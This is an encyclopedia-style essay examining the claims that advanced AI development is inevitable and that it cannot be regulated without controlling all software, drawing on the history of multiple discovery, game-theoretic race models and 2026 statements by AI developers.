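# Is AI development inevitable, and can it be regulated without controlling all code?

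## What the two claims say

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people associate with human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. As these systems have become more capable, governments and AI companies have argued over whether to limit their development. Proposals for limits tend to meet two objections. The *inevitability claim* is that advanced AI will come whatever particular people, firms or states decide. The *all-code claim* is that no government can regulate AI without controlling all software, or all computers.

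The inevitability claim is ambiguous because people mean different things by "advanced AI". Some mean software agents that could take over whole jobs. Others mean superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Hardly anyone doubts that next year's models will beat this year's, but a person can accept that without accepting the much larger claim that somebody must eventually build a superintelligence.

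### The inevitability claim

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI developers, called for slower progress on safety grounds. Pankit Desai, cofounder of the security company Sequretek, gave a typical reply in Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (2026): "You cannot stop these models from getting better." He cited commercial pressure and the chance that China would go ahead if the United States stopped. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, similarly argued that rushing regulation through would mean losing the race to China, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

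A broader version rests on the history of invention. Kevin Kelly argued it for technology in general in *What Technology Wants* (2010), and Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, has since applied it to AI. In an essay, the company predicts that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses now. Drago quotes this passage in *Technocalvinism* to rebut it.

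Most people, though, hear the claim at work or at school. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2024) gives several examples. AI's promoters tell firms that they will fall behind without it, and they tell teachers that students who cannot use it will struggle to find jobs. Its advocates in defence tell governments that China and Russia are already investing. Eisikovits rejects the claim and traces it to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society mostly adapts. Some of his examples concern whether people must *use* AI, which is a separate question from whether someone will build it.

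Put as an argument about building, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. As knowledge and computing power grow, advanced AI becomes possible.
2. Its economic and military advantages are too large to forgo.
3. If one developer or state holds back, a rival will build it and take those advantages.
4. So somebody will build advanced AI, whatever any particular person, firm or state decides.

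Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Premise 1 is about science and engineering and doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Premise 2 is about whether a technology is worth the money and the danger, which it might not be even if it is possible. Premise 3 is a prediction about how competitors behave when one of them stops.

The conclusion is that if any one firm or country abstains, another will step in. It does not follow that AI would arrive if all of them abstained together. To show that it would, a proponent has to add that the rivals will never agree to abstain, or will not keep an agreement. Desai adds something similar, since he doubts that a slowdown could win worldwide support given the present distrust between opposing camps.

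### The all-code claim

W. Russell Neuman, a professor of media technology at New York University, stated this claim briefly in The Boston Globe's *Congress can’t regulate AI. It’s too complex* (2023). He wrote that AI applies mathematical algorithms and "you can't regulate math". He also argued that nobody can distinguish AI from virtually any other technology for processing digital information. An essay on the site From the New World compares regulating AI to regulating statistics, because the term "AI" covers methods that one engineer could write in a night as well as models that cost billions of dollars. The essay argues that nearly every company will use such methods, so a licensing office for AI would supervise what staff across the economy may download or calculate.

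People can hold the claim without disliking regulation. In *How Power Works*, the writer carneross thinks that AI might end civilisation but still expects government rules to fail. He argues that AI software already runs in millions of places, that anyone can download and alter many of the models, and that states can hardly police the manufacture and supply of chips either. The economist Robin Hanson describes a more gradual process in *AI pause regs look risky*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that rules might start with a few large firms but would have to widen as powerful AI gets cheaper, until they risked covering most software and hardware.

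The common core looks like this:

1. AI is software.
2. People can write software on any computer and copy it anywhere.
3. No clear line divides AI from other software.
4. So a government that wants to regulate AI has to control all software, or all the computers that run it.

Two separate worries lead to that conclusion. Premise 2 is about enforcement, since an inspector would have to look inside every machine to find the forbidden program, even with a perfect definition of AI. Premise 3 is about definition. A legislator could not write a rule that covered AI without also covering spreadsheets and search engines, even if surveillance were perfect. Solving one of these problems does not necessarily solve the other. For example, a precise legal definition would not show an inspector where a hidden copy is.

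### Five conclusions of different strength

In ordinary debate both claims slide into several others. At least five conclusions are in circulation:

1. **AI will be built eventually.** This is the inevitability claim with no date attached. Someone who wants a slower pace can accept it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backs "pacing" on the understanding that progress stays rapid but becomes "slower than it otherwise could be", as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports.
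2. **It cannot be delayed.** The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told Rediff that people who think they can control the speed of development are "deluding themselves". How strong a statement this is depends on the length of the delay, and on whose work is delayed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that his company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, in a post that Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces. A pause of that kind at one firm is a far smaller thing than ten years' delay everywhere.
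3. **Its form is fixed.** Mechanize argues that agents able to replace workers entirely will outcompete tools that assist them, so that a choice between the two is an illusion. A person could be sure that powerful AI is coming and have no idea which of these it will be.
4. **No law can govern it.** Few proponents of the all-code claim go quite this far. Neuman and From the New World both want the law to punish people who commit crimes with AI. What they oppose is law aimed at the technology itself.
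5. **One may as well help build it.** For Mechanize the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. This conclusion is about what a person should do, so no forecast can establish it alone. It needs a moral premise as well, for instance that nobody is to blame for contributing to what would have happened anyway. Drago coined "technocalvinism" for the whole package, after the Calvinist doctrine that God settles each person's fate before birth.

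Even committed proponents do not hold all five conclusions. In the passages Drago quotes, Mechanize allows that people may be able to delay this kind of technology or regulate its use, and denies only that they can forgo it. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* calls a permanent block on the most capable models unworkable, but supports formal rules under which developers would submit models for evaluation and release them in stages.

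California's gold shows why the other four do not follow from "eventually". Suppose that somebody was bound to dig up the gold once prospectors had found it. For years, mining companies used hydraulic mining, blasting hillsides apart with jets of water to expose the veins. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) recounts that a court order in effect outlawed the method in 1884, though only after it had devastated the Sacramento Valley. Californians went on mining gold in other ways. So even if the digging was inevitable, the method was not, and the law could still restrict the industry. Delay was possible too, since gravel that the companies would have washed in 1885 stayed where it was. And a miner in the 1870s could be certain that the gold would come out without concluding that he might as well help wash away the valley. The example is only about logic,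 and AI may differ from gold in ways that make some of the stronger conclusions true, but their proponents have to argue for each one.

Supporters of the claim that AI development is inevitable include founders of automation companies, some security and technology specialists, and politicians who see a race with China. Its opponents include ethicists such as Eisikovits, legislators such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and a few industry leaders, including Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Wang urged his colleagues to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. The claim that AI can't be regulated without controlling all code appeals mainly to economists and commentators who distrust regulators, but also to some pessimists about AI, such as carneross. Those who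 reject it include lawmakers and company heads who want rules for a small class of models. Amodei, for example, asks for a risk assessment before a developer trains a new one.

### How developers make a model, and which parts copy

Both arguments depend on what an AI system is. Most of the systems at issue are *models*, which are very large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers make them from code, data and computing power (*compute*).

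The code is surprisingly modest. It lays out the structure of the function and the procedure for improving it, and leaves blank a huge quantity of numbers called *weights*. Nobody writes these by hand. *Training* is the computation that finds them. For a language model it runs roughly as follows:

1. The program takes a stretch of text from the data and cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.
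2. The model, whose weights start out random, assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The program compares this forecast with the token that actually comes next and expresses the error as a single number, the *loss*.
4. It works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction.

In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small step size. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold whatever the model has learned about language and the world. Developers call this long first stage *pretraining* and follow it with shorter rounds of training that reward useful answers or completed tasks. Running the trained model to get answers or actions is called *inference*.

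The unit for all this work is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the training of a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens).

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. The forward pass uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which adjusts the weights, takes about four more operations. Training an imaginary model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An AI chip (a processor built for many such operations in parallel) that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 475 years to do this, and ten thousand of them would take between two and three weeks. Inference skips the backward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per weight for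 each token. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is half a second of arithmetic on one chip.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In mid-2026, Mint gave Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as examples. A model can lose the label when better ones appear.

The ingredients differ greatly in how easily they spread. Code is text, so anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. Collected data is just as easy to copy, although its owners may keep it secret or go to court over it. Finished weights are also a file. At two bytes per weight, the imaginary model above takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and crosses a gigabit connection in under half an hour. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download and run. Most of China's leading models are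 open-weight, according to Mint.

Compute can't be copied the way code can. Someone has to manufacture, house and power each chip, and a chip in use for one training run isn't available for another. A company that obtains a rival's code still has to find the ten thousand chips. Mint predicted that Chinese laboratories would need longer to match Mythos, partly because they have fewer chips and partly because American firms were cracking down on *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one to get some of its abilities at lower cost. Skilled researchers are also scarce. Drago mentions one who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta.

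The weights of a frontier model are therefore expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Training the model takes a large stock of chips and the power to run them. Once training ends, anyone who gets the file needs only enough hardware for inference, which for one user is a tiny fraction of what training took.

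## The argument that inventions arrive when they become possible

The claim that AI development is inevitable starts from the premise that advanced AI becomes possible as knowledge and computing power grow. That premise alone doesn't establish whether or when anyone will build it. Some proponents therefore appeal to the history of invention, arguing that once an invention becomes possible, somebody makes it soon afterwards, and that it hardly matters who.

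Mechanize's founders give an unusually complete version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the essay Drago set out to rebut. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can slow the stream with barriers, but the water eventually reaches the valley floor.

### The argument in the Mechanize essay

The founders start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. People could not make telescopes until they had learned to grind lenses, or light rooms with electricity until they could generate it. The founders call these dependencies the "tech tree", a term from strategy games in which each invention unlocks others, and they argue that people discover the tree rather than design it.

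Proponents of this argument cite inventors who reached the same result independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, unaware of each other, both found that aluminium could be made by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it, the method smelters still use. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran the first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain the next month. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a kind of advance notice, for an almost identical design. Bell's application was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth.

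Whole societies seem to converge as well. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years. They too had irrigated and terraced fields, cities on a rectangular grid, a concept of zero, currency, tax collectors and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist.

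After discussing nuclear power, human cloning and encryption, they narrow their claim to say that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They say AI qualifies because a machine can in principle do any task. They also argue that fully autonomous AI will beat AI that assists people. Their example is that a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. This argument is about costs, so the history of discovery, including Bell and Gray's shared filing date, has no bearing on whether firms will prefer agents to tools.

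The best-supported of these steps is that inventions depend on one another. A "historical tech tree" described in the magazine Asterisk places more than 1,550 technologies on a timeline, with over 1,700 connections between them. For example, the revolving mechanism of Samuel Colt's pistol inspired an astronomer's camera for photographing Venus, which influenced the first movie cameras. But a connection shows only that the later invention needed the earlier one or drew on it. A telescope needs lenses, but having lenses doesn't guarantee that anyone will invent the telescope. The tree's compiler also warns that nobody can use it to predict the next big technology.

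### Where the evidence comes from

Scholars were collecting cases like Hall and Héroult's long before anyone applied them to AI. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber discussed them in an influential 1917 paper. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) recounts that in 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton, also a sociologist, noted that the idea of multiple independent discovery was itself an example, since writers had kept rediscovering it for at least a century and a half.

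Ogburn and Thomas took their cases mainly from histories of science. Their list includes calculus, credited to both Newton and Leibniz, as well as oxygen, natural selection, the telephone and the aluminium process. They acknowledged that one person's contribution was often much more complete than another's, and that historians still disputed several of the claims. The dates can also be far apart. The list gives 1865 for Gregor Mendel's work on heredity and 1900 for the scientists who reached the same results after him. This 35-year gap fits the view that somebody else will eventually find the same thing, but it is poor evidence that they will find it soon.

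Ogburn also answered the obvious objection that many inventions have only one inventor. He said a list of those would prove little, because once an invention is widely known, nobody has any reason to invent it again. That seems right, but it also means the record can't cleanly test the theory, since double inventions count for it but single ones don't count against it. He was much less sure about the wheel. He thought people had very probably invented it only once, and that nobody could describe the conditions of the time fully enough to explain why it appeared where it did.

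Merton (1961) went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, arguing in a passage quoted by Barnett and colleagues that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those that occur only once are the ones that need a special explanation. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an introduction to Merton's work, part of his evidence was the scientist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown until other people had made them again. Merton still thought great scientists were important, because a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would between them have found the same things eventually.

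The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, extended the argument from single discoveries to the whole course of technology. He believed that productive technology follows a fixed sequence, in which the steam mill comes after the hand mill because it is the next stage. He knew of no empirical studies of the question but offered three pieces of suggestive evidence. The first was simultaneous discovery, for which he relied on Merton. The second was that technology seems to advance in small steps, so that nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. The third was that many scientists, he thought, would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead. He wrote that none of this was proof, and warned that people easily mistake the order in which things happened for the order in which they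 had to happen.

Heilbroner's explanation of why inventions might follow a sequence is more useful. People can apply only what they know and make only what their industries can produce. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. To make steam power profitable, James Watt and Matthew Boulton had to fit a piston closely to a large iron cylinder, which required a metalworking trade and the beginnings of a machine-tool industry. Those required capital built up over generations. If Heilbroner is right, when an invention becomes possible depends on what people have paid for and built as well as on what they understand.

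### What multiple discovery shows

The lists support the inevitability claim where it concerns one person or one laboratory. If Bell had fallen ill in early 1876, the world would still have had the telephone, from Gray. Similarly, if an AI researcher resigns on principle, someone else will probably find what he was about to find.

The rivalry between Bell and Gray is much weaker support for the claim that the telephone would have been invented no matter what anyone did. They worked in the same country, under the same patent law, and each stood to gain from being first. Their rivalry doesn't show what would have happened to the telephone if Congress had abolished patents in 1870.

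Merton saw part of this problem. He thought a discovery virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated *and* enough investigators had turned to the problem. Writing about research funding, he warned that if funders gave only one grant or very few for a problem, its solution might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. But historians usually don't know how many people tried and failed to make a discovery, so they can't say how many it takes to make success likely.

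A small calculation shows how much the numbers matter. Suppose that each team working on a problem has a 10% chance of solving it within ten years, independently of the others. With *n* teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

Suppose each team working on a problem has an independent 10% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one team succeeds is about 96% with thirty teams and about 27% with three. For the discovery to appear on a list like Ogburn and Thomas's, at least two teams have to succeed, and the chance of that is about 82% with thirty teams and less than 3% with three. These figures are invented, but with other figures too, a collection of multiple discoveries will draw heavily on crowded fields, where somebody was likely to succeed anyway. It therefore provides very little evidence about problems that few people worked on. The number of people who work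 on a problem depends partly on whether anyone will pay them.

A technology may also fail to spread after it is discovered. Heilbroner gives the example of interchangeable parts, which let a workshop assemble a machine from standard pieces instead of filing each piece to fit. The system was a multiple discovery, appearing in France and then independently in England. It failed to catch on in either country, for lack of government interest or demand. It succeeded in the United States, mainly because the government supported it, labour was expensive and no guilds obstructed it. The sociologist MacKenzie cites an older case from the historian Marc Bloch. Medieval lords apparently tried to suppress hand mills because central water mills made it easier to exact dues from the peasants. Both kinds of mill existed, and the lords' interests affected which one people used.

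Multiple discoveries are also not evidence of whether a technology can be regulated. Two people invented the telephone in the same year, but that doesn't show whether a government could license telephone companies or set their prices. A determinist who argues that no law can limit a technology because somebody will discover it needs separate evidence about how laws work.

### Inventions that came late or not at all

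If inventions follow quickly once they become possible, long delays should be rare, but some were very long. An hourglass needs blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East first made about 2,000 years ago, and people had been telling the time with water clocks for far longer. Yet Asterisk reports that the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks in Europe. Some unknown difficulty may have delayed it, but none is obvious.

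Drago criticizes the essay's comparison of the Aztecs with the Spanish. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys, and the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but they had no carts. Drago disputes the common explanation that they lacked suitable animals to pull carts, because people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts themselves, and the Incas, who had llamas, loaded the animals' backs instead. If the cart was more efficient, he argues, then either societies have some choice about what to pursue or the best technology doesn't always appear. He adds that Greek craftsmen made a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody built anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete went out of use for nearly two thousand years.

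Other critics find the likeness between Aztecs and Spaniards superficial. The list of shared features includes city squares and dyed cotton, but only the Spaniards had ocean-going ships, which allowed them to reach Mexico.

*Technological inevitability* (2008) adds the water mill, which existed in the ancient world but was never fully developed there. All these examples, however, are of things that somebody made at some point. Historians can tell that the hourglass was late because it was eventually invented. A feasible device that nobody ever made leaves no patent or museum specimen. Nobody knows how many such devices there are, so the share of possible inventions that were made soon after they became possible is unknown.

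Another difficulty is that knowing an invention is coming is not enough to predict its effects, as movable type shows. Printers in China had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg used it in Europe. But written Chinese has thousands of characters, which made a full set of type laborious to produce, while European printers needed only a small alphabet. Movable type changed Europe profoundly and had far less effect in China.

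Critics of the essay have also objected that a few people at a few moments have a disproportionate influence on history. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it. Reporting it might have led to nuclear war. This is a fairly weak argument about invention, since Petrov's decision did not determine who would invent what, but it does count against the essay's larger claim that hard constraints have already fixed the future of civilisation.

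### How a determinist can answer

A careful determinist has a good reply to most of these cases. Movable type spread slowly in China because it was expensive to use there, which fits Barnett and colleagues' claim that physical constraints and economic incentives together decide the matter. The Mesoamericans lacked carts while they were cut off from people who had them. In a connected world, if one society overlooks a useful device, another will find it and the first can copy it. AI research today is about as connected and crowded as a field can be, so Merton's condition of many investigators plainly holds, and the example with three teams looks like the wrong comparison.

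Drago anticipates some of this. He says that if a determinist can always ask for more time, no evidence could count against the theory. A cart that arrives from Spain is also a case of diffusion, not invention. He finds the same fault in the essay's narrower claim, because nobody can produce a counterexample if a technology counts as decisive only when people have failed to resist it.

This is a fair complaint about anyone who judges a technology's advantages after the event, but it doesn't refute determinism itself. A determinist could name in advance the technologies that offer a decisive advantage and state how many years each may take to arrive. Those claims could then be proved wrong. The essay does neither, which makes it hard to test.

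The reply about a connected world also largely shifts the argument from the history of discovery to investment and competition. It depends on many teams having the money to continue and on rivals copying one another. Both of those could change, unlike the dates of the telephone patents.

*Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, argues for a more moderate determinism, in which the way a society produces things shapes it deeply. Rice farmers, for example, need shared irrigation and have to agree on when to drain their fields, while a family can grow wheat on its own. But it responds to the essay's image of the stream by pointing out that much of the world's water is in lakes, clouds and glaciers, and that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. On this view, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but how that happened varied widely. The United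 States became independent quickly and Canada slowly, and in India hundreds of thousands of people died. A person can therefore believe that economic forces determine the eventual outcome and still think it is worth fighting over how society gets there.

Heilbroner reached a similar conclusion. He recommended a "soft determinism" about the influence of machines on social relations, and he accepted that rewards and public policy partly decide where technology advances. He also thought the problem of technological determinism belonged to a particular period, when technical change had become very rapid but the agencies for guiding it were still rudimentary. The problem would remain, he wrote, until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967, so he evidently thought such control was possible.

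### What the essay grants about delay and hardware

Barnett and colleagues allow for delay and for regulation of use, so their essay doesn't support the claim that regulating AI requires controlling all code. If a government can regulate the use of something as valuable as AI, it must be able to do so without controlling all software, unless total control is feasible, which they don't suggest. "Use" doesn't obviously cover limits on how developers train models, though "delay" might.

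They want people to hasten full automation because it would bring new medical cures and great abundance sooner. This advice makes sense only if human effort can change the date. If more effort can bring it forward, less effort can presumably delay it.

They have a commercial reason to recommend haste. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, and Drago suspects that the company argues for inevitability because it needs recruits. He adds that people who really thought an outcome inevitable wouldn't have to work for it, and compares the company to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. That argument fails because a person can work to speed up something he considers certain, or to be the one who profits from it. Drago also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to serve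 individual users and does better if engineers believe there is an alternative to full automation.

Neither commercial interest settles whether the argument is right. The telephone patent filings were made on the same day no matter who cites them, and the Maya had no carts even if that fact serves Drago's interests. But a commercial interest does justify looking more closely at how an author chose the examples, and at any figure given without the calculation behind it.

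Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of Nvidia, the chip designer, that enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in March 2023. Barnett and colleagues present the two-year gap between available compute and training as a sign of how soon inventions arrive once they are possible, but they don't show the calculation, and GPT-4 is a single case.

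If the estimate is right, a developer could have had the right ideas before about 2020 and still not had enough chips to train the model. The supply of hardware therefore helped determine when the model could be built. Nvidia's revenue, in turn, depended on what customers decided to buy.

The estimate is also a problem for Drago's argument that deliberate choices brought general AI decades closer. His examples include Google's decision to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the donations that funded OpenAI's early work as a nonprofit. If the necessary chips didn't exist until 2020, those choices can't have produced GPT-4 much before then. But they may well explain why somebody was ready to use the chips within two years instead of ten.

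Ten thousand chips could train the imaginary model with 100 billion weights in under three weeks. A developer with the same code and data and equally good staff, but only a hundred chips, would need nearly five years. Unless the developer found a way to train the model with less computation, a shortage or a rule that limited it to a hundred chips would delay the model by years, even though the developer would still know how to build it.

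## The argument that competition forces every developer to continue

A company can have the knowledge and chips to train a more capable model and still decide against it. The usual reply is that someone else will build it. According to this argument about incentives, each developer continues because stopping alone would mean giving up the profits or military advantage while leaving the danger nearly as great. The argument can hold even if nobody wants advanced AI soon and every developer fears the result.

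The argument depends on two claims. The first is that a rival will build whatever a developer chooses not to build, and the second is that the developer would lose more than it achieves by stopping. A person can accept the first and reject the second. For instance, a laboratory far behind the leaders can't affect when someone builds a powerful model, but it also has little chance of winning, so it may lose hardly anything by stopping. Competition forces a developer to continue only if stopping would leave it worse off.

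### How competition selects for adopters

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that could make technological determinism true on a large scale. He called it *military–economic adaptationism*. People who study one technology closely often find that its form depended on local politics and on who happened to be involved. Dafoe suggested that they and the determinists could both be right, because they look at different scales. Over long periods and across many societies, military and economic competition narrows the range of outcomes. Roughly, it works like this:

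1. A new technology makes the states or firms that adopt it richer or stronger.
2. Some adopt it early, while others refuse or hesitate.
3. Those that refuse lose wars or customers to the adopters, or they take fright and copy them.
4. Eventually nearly every state or firm that still has any power uses the technology, whatever its members first wanted.

Suppose a kingdom bans firearms on principle. It can keep the ban until a neighbour with firearms invades, or until fear of that neighbour changes the king's mind. In either case, there will be firearms on both sides of the border a century later.

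Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, so stronger competition between states makes leaders more willing to pass policies that speed adoption. This supports Dafoe's mechanism, but on their account the pressure depends on how the international system is arranged, so it can weaken. They also point out that states rely overwhelmingly on technology from abroad. A country that fears falling behind can often wait for somebody else's invention and copy it, so a tendency to adopt is rather weak evidence that a country must be first to build something untried.

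The mechanism also works only if the technology strengthens whoever adopts it. A state that built an AI system it couldn't control might weaken itself, and competition would then favour its more cautious rivals, provided the damage stayed inside its borders. If the damage reached everyone, no cautious society would be left to benefit.

### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known mathematical treatment of an AI race, models this sort of danger with *n* teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster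 with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

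In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. The calculation has three steps:

1. The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* · *e*, so it expects to gain ε · *s* · *e*/μ.
2. It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*.
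3. The team stops cutting when gain and cost are equal, which happens at

*s* = μ/(*e* · *n*),

or at complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more.

With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose *s* = 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two. Raising μ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

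Less obviously, information increases the risk. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither knows its own or the other's capability. It rises to 33% if each knows only its own, and to about 42% if each knows both. When both are known, a leader with a close competitor cuts corners to stay ahead.

The model assumes that every team races and that one of them finishes, so it doesn't show that competition makes AI inevitable. The teams choose only how careful to be. In the model, teams who all dread a disaster can still end up running a very high risk of one. The size of that risk depends partly on things people can change, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and agreeing to take more care than teams would at equilibrium.

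### A two-player example

A model can test whether competition forces anyone to race only if the players can choose not to. Suppose two sides each choose to race or to slow down, with numbers invented for illustration. The prize is worth 100. They share it equally if both race or both slow down, and a side that races alone takes all of it. Each side would lose *L* in a disaster. The probability of a disaster is 0 if both slow down, 0.10 if one races and 0.13 if both race.

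Each side's payoff is its share of the prize minus the expected loss from disaster. If both race and *L* is 200, for example, each gets 50 − 0.13 × 200 = 24. The table gives one side's payoff in every case.

| What happens | *L* = 200 | *L* = 1,000 | *L* = 2,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both slow | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| This side races alone | 80 | 0 | −100 |
| This side slows alone | −20 | −100 | −200 |
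| Both race | 24 | −80 | −210 |

When *L* is 200, racing is better whatever the rival does. If the rival slows, racing brings 80 instead of 50, and if the rival races, it brings 24 instead of −20. So both race and get 24, although each would get 50 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it is usually what people have in mind when they say that competition leaves no choice.

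When *L* is 1,000, each side should do what it expects its rival to do. Slowing is better if the rival slows (50 versus 0), and racing is slightly better if the rival races (−80 versus −100). This is an *assurance game* with two stable outcomes, and both sides prefer the one where they both slow.

When *L* is 2,000, slowing is best whatever the rival does. Even if the rival is already racing, joining in raises the probability of disaster by three percentage points. That adds an expected loss of 60, which is more than the half share of the prize that racing would win.

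With these probabilities, the prisoner's dilemma ends once *L* passes 500, and above about 1,667 slowing is best whatever the other developer does. The range between those values exists because the second racer adds so little danger. If the probability with two racers were 0.20 instead of 0.13, slowing would be best whatever the other developer does at any *L* above 500. "Someone else will" is therefore a much better argument when a developer's own participation barely changes the risk.

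Each side's choice depends on what it believes about the danger. A side that puts the loss at 1,000 but thinks every probability is a fifth as high is back in the prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides disagree, and one believes *L* is 200 while the other believes it is 1,000, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second will race too if it knows this. A rival that puts the loss at 2,000 would still not race.

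Competition therefore makes racing unavoidable only under some beliefs about risk. Unlike those in the example, real developers choose repeatedly and can respond to one another. There are also more than two of them, so a slowdown requires more parties to trust each other.

### When a forecast helps to fulfil itself

In the assurance game, a side has to guess what its rival will do. Call the probability that the rival slows *p*. With *L* at 1,000, the expected payoffs are

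slowing: 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*)

racing: 0*p* − 80(1 − *p*)

Slowing is better when *p*, the chance that the rival slows, is above 2/7, or about 29%. A government that puts this chance at 40% should therefore slow. If its advisers persuade it that nobody ever gives up a technology this valuable, and its estimate falls to 20%, it should race instead. If the other government hears similar advice, both will race, and the advisers' prediction will come true partly because they made it.

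This doesn't make the forecast false. When *L* is 200 or 2,000, no forecast about the rival changes the best choice. In the middle range, a side needs to be at least 76% confident in its rival before it slows if *L* is 600, but only about 5% confident if *L* is 1,500. A hopeful forecast can also do harm, since a side that wrongly trusts its rival ends up with −100.

Developers can't rely on promises alone, because one that intends to race has as much reason to call for a slowdown as one that would join it. Both do better if the rival slows. Evidence that a rival has stopped is far more useful, which is why proposals for a slowdown emphasize verification, for example by auditors inside the laboratories. But Armstrong and colleagues' result about information suggests that an inspector would ideally confirm that a rival has stopped training without revealing how far it had progressed.

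### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. By June, Anthropic had since pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, dismisses this as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because some rival was bound to refuse.

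In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported more than 1,100 signatures on 28 July, and the count later reached 1,171. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped create *common knowledge* that coordination might be needed. Players in an assurance game lack this kind of knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it.

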